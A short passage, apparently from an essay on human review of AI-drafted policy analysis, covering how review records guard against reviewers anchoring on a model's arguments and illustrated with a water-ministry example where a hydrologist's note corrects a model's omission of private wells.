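The reviewer's reasons are most useful if she wrote them before seeing the model's, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated the agent's arguments as their own. Software can save most of the other items in the record automatically. Managers can also use the record to watch staff, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge in their own monitoring proposals. If managers rank reviewers by speed or number of changes, reviewers will try to improve those numbers instead of looking for errors.

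In the water ministry, the record might show that the model's draft left out private wells and projected a shortage of 80 million cubic metres. It would also show that the hydrologist wrote "count private wells" before opening the draft, that including them reduced the projected shortage to 30 million, and that the recommendation then changed from building the plant to buying the land and waiting.
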